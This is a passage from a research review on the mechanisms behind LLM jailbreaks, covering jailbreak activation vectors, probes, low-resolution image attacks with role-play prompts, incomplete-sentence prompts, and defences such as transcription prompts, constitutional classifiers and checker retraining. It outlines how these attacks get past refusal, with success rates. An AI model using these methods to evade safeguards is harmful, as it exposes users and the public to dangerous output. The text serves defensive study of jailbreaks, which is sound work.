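jailbreak vector = average of (activations with the jailbreak − activations without it)

They then subtracted one attack's vector from a model's activations while it responded to other attacks. For each attack, they used 20 examples that had previously succeeded, so the starting success rate was 100%. Subtracting a jailbreak vector lowered the average rate to 14% or less in every case. A random vector of the same size lowered it only to 57–71%, and some of that reduction came from broken or irrelevant answers. Adding a jailbreak vector made the models comply with 27–93% of plain harmful requests,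 compared with 0–19% for a random vector.

The vectors worked across attacks that Wei and colleagues would attribute to mismatched generalization and others they would attribute to competing objectives. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Ball and colleagues suggest that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

A jailbreak vector contains everything that differs between the two prompts, including the change from refusing to complying. Subtracting the vector could restore refusal by reversing that change, even if the attacks had caused it in different ways. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that jailbreaks have a similar effect on the model, but weaker evidence that they have the same cause.

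Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) analyzed 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* and reached a different conclusion. They trained probes to predict from the last token of a prompt whether it would succeed against each of five open models. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that can detect nonlinear patterns, such as two features that matter only in combination. The probes that combined all the layers were right at least 70% of the time on methods that had appeared in their training data.

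The probes did much worse when Kirch and colleagues left one jailbreak method out of training and tested them on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

The probes may also have transferred poorly because some of them learned to identify methods instead of the cause of success. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%. A probe that only recognises the method could predict success with 90% accuracy, but it would have no basis for a prediction about a new method. Success rates varied widely in the study. Against Ministral 8B, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. This explanation does not apply if the training data contained equal numbers of successes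 and failures for each method.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' activations on 100 plain harmful requests. The table shows average compliance over the five models.

| Probe used to change the activations | Towards compliance | Towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Small neural network | 41.0% | 4.8% |

The neural network had larger effects, which suggests that some of the relevant features are nonlinear. However, the comparison is not entirely even, because the linear method adds the same vector everywhere, while the neural network method adjusts each activation in several steps. The requests contained no jailbreak, so the probes must have learned something about compliance that isn't specific to one jailbreak method. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not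 detect.

These findings are compatible if jailbreaks interfere with refusal in different ways but the model produces refusals in much the same way. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports this view, because the harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. He et al. likewise found that the most important heads for refusal and agreement were in the same places in Llama 2 and in Vicuna, which other developers fine-tuned from Llama.

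Models may also produce harmful answers through a common mechanism. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removing selected parameters from the two Qwen2.5 models cut the share of clearly harmful answers to Base64 requests from about 20% to 2–3%. This intervention affects how the models write harmful answers, but doesn't explain why they failed to refuse.

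If different jailbreaks share a final step, jailbreak vectors would be useful for defence but less useful for identifying causes. Subtracting a vector might restore refusal whether the model had run short of computation, had never learned to refuse prompts of that kind, or was following a competing instruction.

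## Does refusal return when tasks are separated or the model is retrained?

A remedy can help show why a jailbreak works if it changes only one thing. Researchers can remove the other tasks from the prompt without retraining the model. If the model then refuses, those tasks were probably why the jailbreak worked. Or they can keep the tasks and train the model on examples of the attack. If it then refuses, it had enough computation for the safety judgement, at least after that training. Most published remedies change more than one thing, so their results are harder to interpret.

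### Requests in blurred images

*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* reports a remedy that involves separating the tasks. Some developers now give models long texts as images, because an image can take fewer tokens than the words in it, and lowering the resolution reduces the number further. The researchers collected 770 harmful requests and put each into a role-play prompt that also dictated the opening words of the answer. They rendered the prompts as images at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI), and tested ten models. Three language models judged the responses, and a person decided the 4.1% of cases in which they disagreed.

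| Model | Success as plain text | Success as a sharp image (300 DPI) | Highest success at any resolution | Words the model read correctly at that resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 42.9% (60 DPI) | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 2.1% | 32.5% (60 DPI) | 82% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 4.7% | 47.1% (60 DPI) | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 35.1% | 67.4% (45 DPI) | 88% |
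| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 58.3% | 66.7% (90 DPI) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 48.1% | 57.5% (150 DPI) | 99% |

At 15 DPI the models could hardly read anything, and none of the ten gave harmful answers to more than 1% of the requests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share rose to 42.9% at 60 DPI, then fell to 11.4% at 120 DPI and 0.1% at 150 DPI, where the model read 99% of the words. The researchers attribute the rise to the effort of deciphering the letters.

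Two models in the table fit this explanation poorly. GLM-4.5V answered 58.3% of the requests in sharp images, twice its rate for plain text, although it read more than 99% of the words. Gemini 2.5 Flash was most vulnerable at a resolution where it read almost everything. For GLM-4.5V, putting text in an image seems to weaken refusal even when the text is easy to read, as mismatched generalization predicts. But GPT-4.1 and Doubao were safer with sharp images than with text, so safety training can carry over to images.

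The role-play prompt also matters a great deal. The researchers repeated part of the test with the harmful requests alone.

| Content of the image | Doubao, sharp | Doubao, degraded | Qwen3-VL, sharp | Qwen3-VL, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3.5% | 9.2% | 3.1% | 11.7% |
| Request in the role-play prompt | 5.2% | 47.1% | 35.1% | 67.4% |

Low resolution alone added 6 to 9 percentage points. With the role-play prompt, it added 42 points for Doubao and 32 for Qwen3-VL. The researchers conclude that the role play amplifies an existing weakness, but the blur could equally be amplifying the role play, which works mainly through competing objectives. The role-play prompt is also longer than the bare request, so it gives the model more blurred text to read.

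The judges' instructions may also have raised the rates. The judges had to count a supportive attitude towards an obviously harmful request as unsafe, even if the answer gave no useful details. A model that misread part of the request but began with the dictated words of agreement might therefore have counted as jailbroken.

Blurring a sharp image raised jailbreak success from 3.5% to 46.9% with Doubao and from 8.1% to 64.9% with Qwen3-VL, while noise, distortion, stray lines, large pixels and covered patches raised it only to between 9.5% and 17.8%. Overload could explain the difference if blurred images take far more effort to read than the others. To test this, the researchers would need to measure how accurately the models read each kind of image. If two kinds of damage reduced reading accuracy equally but only one weakened refusal, effort would not explain the difference.

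### A late sign of harm

To look for a signal of harm inside the model, the researchers also trained a probe for each layer on 120 harmful and 120 harmless texts, holding back a fifth of them for testing. They then applied the probes to images. The probes classified sharp images of harmful requests as harmful in the early layers, but degraded images only in deeper layers.

The researchers combine this with earlier work suggesting that refusal depends mostly on early layers. If so, a model that uses its early layers to work out the letters recognises the harm too late to refuse. This is the most precise version of capacity exhaustion tested on a jailbreak, because it identifies layers as the resource the model runs short of.

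The delay could also occur because early layers represent blurred words differently from typed ones, so that probes trained on text miss a sign of harm that is already there. Training a second set of probes on blurred images would show whether the information was absent or only in another form. Neither set would show that the model uses this information. Researchers could test that by strengthening the sign of harm in the early layers, up to its level for a sharp image, and checking whether the model refuses.

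A shortage of layers is also a weaker explanation for models that reason before they answer, because they can work out the words first and judge them later. Yet Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, had the largest rise of all ten models, from 36.7% on text to 86.2% at 60 DPI.

The researchers ruled out a low total amount of computation as a sufficient explanation for the jailbreak. A degraded image produces fewer tokens than a sharp one, so the model does less computation on it. They added blank space to the degraded images until these produced about as many tokens as the sharp ones, eight to ten times as many as before. The jailbreak's success rate changed only from 47.1% to 42.1% with Doubao and from 67.4% to 69.4% with Qwen3-VL. However, the blank space may not supply computation that the model can use for reading.

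### Transcribe, judge, then answer

The remedy was a single prompt that told the model to first transcribe the image exactly, then decide whether the text was harmful, and finally respond, refusing if it was. The attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL fell from about 67% to 4%, and the other models tested also became about as safe with degraded images as with sharp ones.

Three models wrongly refused none of 300 harmless questions about documents, so the remedy didn't simply make them refuse everything. Their answers also matched the correct text more closely, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1 rising from 0.39 to 0.55 for Qwen3-VL, from 0.35 to 0.48 for Doubao and from 0.21 to 0.36 for GPT-4.1. This gives some support to capacity exhaustion, since doing the reading first helped with ordinary work as well as with refusal. But questions about documents are easy to recognise as harmless, so a stricter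 test of wrongful refusal would use harmless questions that sound dangerous. The remedy also doubled the average length of the output.

Capacity exhaustion easily explains why refusal returns, because the model finishes reading before it judges. However, the instruction to judge safety also reminds the model to refuse harmful requests, and the results suggest that this reminder caused much of the improvement. If the remedy only removed the effort of reading, the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL should have fallen to about 35%, the rate for sharp images, or 31%, the rate for plain text. It fell by 63 points to 4%, so something other than easier reading must account for roughly 30 of those points.

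The result of a smaller test is consistent with this. With unusual lettering at 300 DPI, which is presumably easier to read, the same instructions cut the jailbreak success rate against Doubao from 3.8% to 1.0%.

Separating the steps would show how much each contributes. The table gives the result each explanation predicts if it alone applies.

| What the model has to do | Overload | Unfamiliar form | Missing reminder |
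|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the blurred request, then answer it | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Little change |
| Judge the blurred request's safety without transcribing it, then answer | Little change | Little change | Refusal returns |
| Transcribe a harmless blurred image, then answer a harmful request in ordinary text | Refusal stays weak | Refusal returns | Little change |

Like the rewriting defence of Broomfield and colleagues, transcription alone can't distinguish overload from unfamiliarity. The last test separates the two because the model still has to do the work but sees the request in its familiar form. This is similar to a load task, except that the load is reading.

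### Is blurred text simply unlike the training data?

The researchers argue that being out of distribution can't explain the jailbreak, because the model treats degraded but readable images as normal input. They recorded the activations of Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking for images at different resolutions and used t-SNE to plot them in two dimensions, where similar activations should lie close together. The unreadable images at 15 and 30 DPI formed separate clusters, while the degraded but readable ones lay among the sharp images.

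This argument compares degraded images with the wrong examples. If they lie close to sharp images, the model can read them, but that is only half of what mismatched generalization requires. They must also lie far from the harmful examples in safety training, and the map contains none of those examples. A flat map also drops most of the information in the activations, so two groups of images could overlap on it and still differ along the one direction that matters for refusal.

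The probe results suggest such a difference. If the probes separate degraded from sharp images in the early layers, the activations there differ in some way. The researchers interpret that difference as delay, but it could also mean that safety training never linked this form of the request to refusal. Fine-tuning the model to refuse some requests in blurred images, with harmless blurred images mixed in, would test this more directly than the map does.

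### Giving the judgement to another model

Developers can separate the tasks completely by having a second model judge the request. That model doesn't have to answer, so answering can't use up its computation. Such a checker stopped few of the bijection learning attacks described earlier, but the researchers had not trained it for ciphers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for this purpose at Anthropic. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate requests and answers for each topic. They produced more examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising these, often in several ways at once. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it midway.

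One comparison used a sample of prompts from people Anthropic had paid to attack an earlier version of the system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

The classifiers had special training as well as a separate task, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that the main model lacked the computation to judge and answer at once. Sharma and colleagues also ran a fairer test of separation, using checkers without that training. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, with plain instructions, with reasoning before its verdict, or with 32 worked examples. They report that none of these matched classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. Training mattered more than computation in this comparison, since the larger model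 had the same separate task and, in one version, extra time to reason.

The researchers also tested the trained classifiers on disguises missing from their training. They wrote a new constitution about chemical weapons and assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used only new techniques and transformations. They kept only attempts that worked on a model without safety training, so that garbled prompts could not count as blocked attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and the system with both classifiers blocked 95%. That system refused only 0.38 percentage points more of Claude's ordinary traffic, but it flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a set of graduate-level science problems. The researchers used their jailbreak collection to set the classifiers' sensitivity, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

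Mismatched generalization means that safety training often covers less than the model's abilities do. Safety training can still generalize to some new forms, as it did with these unseen disguises. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when trained on more kinds of transformation, which fits this explanation well. Larger classifiers also did better with the same training data, and the larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unseen disguises. That could reflect greater capacity or the wider range of text that a larger model learns to read in pretraining.

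The 95% is harder to interpret because the output classifier performed better on the attempts with unseen disguises than on the others. Sharma and colleagues point out that a new disguise for a question doesn't have to produce an unfamiliar answer. Many of the test cases may therefore not have been new to the output classifier. Some of these jailbreaks also made the main model write worse answers, which were probably easier to flag.

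They also trained the input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, regardless of the message's topic. A classifier with this rule can block an encoded request without decoding it or recognising the harm, but it also blocks harmless puzzles in code. Attackers have since found other ways around the system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports new weaknesses, including vulnerability to harmful requests split into fragments and spread through harmless text.

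### Learning from one example of an attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion restored refusal by retraining the model on a few hundred past-tense examples, but past-tense prompts give the model almost no extra work. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried retraining against attacks that demand more work, using far fewer examples, though they retrained a separate checker, not the model that answers.

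Peng and colleagues used six kinds of attack, including ciphers, many-shot prompts and requests hidden in tasks such as completing a program. The checker was Llama Guard 2, the classifier that failed to flag the overload prompts of Upadhayay and colleagues. The researchers took one successful example of each attack, had a language model make 1,000 attempts to imitate it, and fine-tuned the checker on the results and an equal number of harmless prompts.

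Training the checker on some kinds of attack also helped it stop altered versions of them, but less effectively. For ciphers, the training examples used the Caesar cipher or numerical character codes, and the altered version used Morse code. The attack success rate, averaged over the three models that the checker protected (GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B), fell by 99.6% for the kinds of attack in the training data and by 93.6% for altered versions. The share of the original success rate that remained was about 16 times as large for altered attacks (6.4%) as for familiar ones (0.4%).

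The checker had the same number of layers before and after training, and the prompts were no easier to read, so a lack of suitable examples explains most of this checker's failures. Calling this "one example" understates how much training it took, though. When the researchers repeated the original examples instead of generating variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants.

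It is also unclear what the checker learned. Peng and colleagues tested another defence, which blocks any prompt that matches a list of text patterns written by a language model. After one example of each attack, this list cut the success rate on familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it did much worse on altered versions. The list cannot recognize harm, so a large fall in success on familiar attacks doesn't show that the checker can. The fine-tuned checker generalized better, so it probably learned more than surface features, but it may still have learned that strings of numbers are suspicious. The researchers counted wrongful refusals only on ordinary conversations, which would rarely include a harmless question in cipher.

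### When retraining doesn't carry over

Retraining the model that answers has often been less successful. Sharma and colleagues say they turned to separate classifiers partly because fine-tuning models on successful attacks did not generalize reliably, such as from ordinary text to code.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) studies an attack that adds almost no work for the model. The prompt states a harmful request but stops mid-sentence, after a few words that invite the model to go on. The researchers wrote nine kinds of ending for 210 requests. When the model refused, it mostly did so after finishing the sentence, by which time it had often written something harmful. This is a clear case of competing objectives, since the tendency to complete a sentence works against the tendency to refuse.

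Incomplete prompts raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 32.9% to 57.9% in tests that left out the markers chat software puts around a user's message. With the markers, the rate rose only from 16.7% to 18.2%, which fits the earlier finding that Llama 3 refuses much less without them. Qwen3-4B was more vulnerable with the markers, and its rate rose from 42.4% to 65.5%.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 incomplete harmful prompts, each followed by an immediate refusal. The prompts ended with a comma, an introduction to an example or an introduction to a method. Of these endings, only the introduction to a method clearly lost its effect. Among endings not used in training, numbered steps also became less effective, but most others changed little or became slightly more effective. After the same training, Qwen3-4B refused sooner, but attacks succeeded more often and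 the quality of its text declined. The researchers suspect that abrupt refusals conflicted with Qwen's tendency to reinterpret a harmful request as a safe one.

Capacity exhaustion explains little here, because every ending is only a few words long and the endings can hardly differ in how much computation they leave for the safety judgement. Refusal learned for one ending didn't carry over to others, which fits mismatched generalization, with refusal tied to particular phrases. But mismatched generalization also predicts that training on examples with a given ending should restore refusal for that ending, and for some endings it barely did. Kim and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "for example" are so common in harmless text that the model couldn't learn to treat them as a warning. Competing objectives may be the better explanation, with a habit from pretraining too strong for 1,000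 examples to overcome.

A further experiment supports this. The researchers found neurons, individual units within the layers, whose activity rises at the end of sentences. Doubling that activity made two small models refuse sooner and write fewer harmful continuations, although quadrupling it produced unrelated text. The models had no additional training or layers. Making them more likely to end the sentence was enough to bring out refusals they could already produce.

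### Does training make the judgement cheaper?

A supporter of capacity exhaustion can still reply that retraining reduced the computation needed for the judgement, as in the earlier 32-layer example. If so, the return of refusal doesn't show that the model had enough computation before retraining.

One way to make the judgement easier is to check a request's form instead of its content. The rule against ciphers does this explicitly, and the list of text patterns checks only form. A model could learn a similar shortcut during fine-tuning, and the rise in refusals of harmless requests after past-tense training suggests that this sometimes happens. Researchers can detect a shortcut by testing harmless requests in the same form as the attack. If the retrained model refuses those too, it has learned to avoid the form, and its success against the attack is weak evidence about whether judging the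 content previously took too much capacity.

The more interesting possibility is that the model makes the same judgement faster. Blurred images would be a good test of this, because probes have already measured how early the sign of harm appears. Researchers could fine-tune a copy of a model to refuse harmful requests in blurred images and answer harmless ones. If refusal returned and the sign of harm moved to earlier layers, training would have reduced the capacity needed for the judgement, as the capacity account requires. If refusal returned but the sign appeared as late as before, the delay had not prevented refusal, and the model had only needed to learn to use the information.

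Researchers could train a second copy of the model only on harmless blurred text and a third on sharp text as a control, as in the test proposed earlier for codes. If only the second copy began to refuse harmful requests in blurred images, difficulty reading the text was part of the reason the model had failed to refuse them.

If fine-tuning had reduced the computation needed for safety judgements in general, it should have helped with all nine endings of the incomplete prompts, which add about the same small amount of work. It helped with only a few, so any saving would have to be specific to the forms that the model had practised. Under this version of the capacity account, models run short of computation mainly on forms that their safety training missed, and most of its predictions are the same as those of mismatched generalization.

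The capacity explanation still makes one different prediction, that a heavy enough load should defeat even the judgement that takes less computation. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested this or fine-tuned a model on load tasks. Researchers could test it with the lookup exercise of Dong and colleagues. They could train Llama3-8B to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones after exercises of several sizes, then add more queries than the training exercises contained. At each size, they would have to check that the model could still do the lookups and answer the harmless requests. They would also need the control described earlier, with the answers to the lookups printed in the prompt. If refusal failed only when the model had to do the lookups itself, even after training, some real limit on computation would remain.
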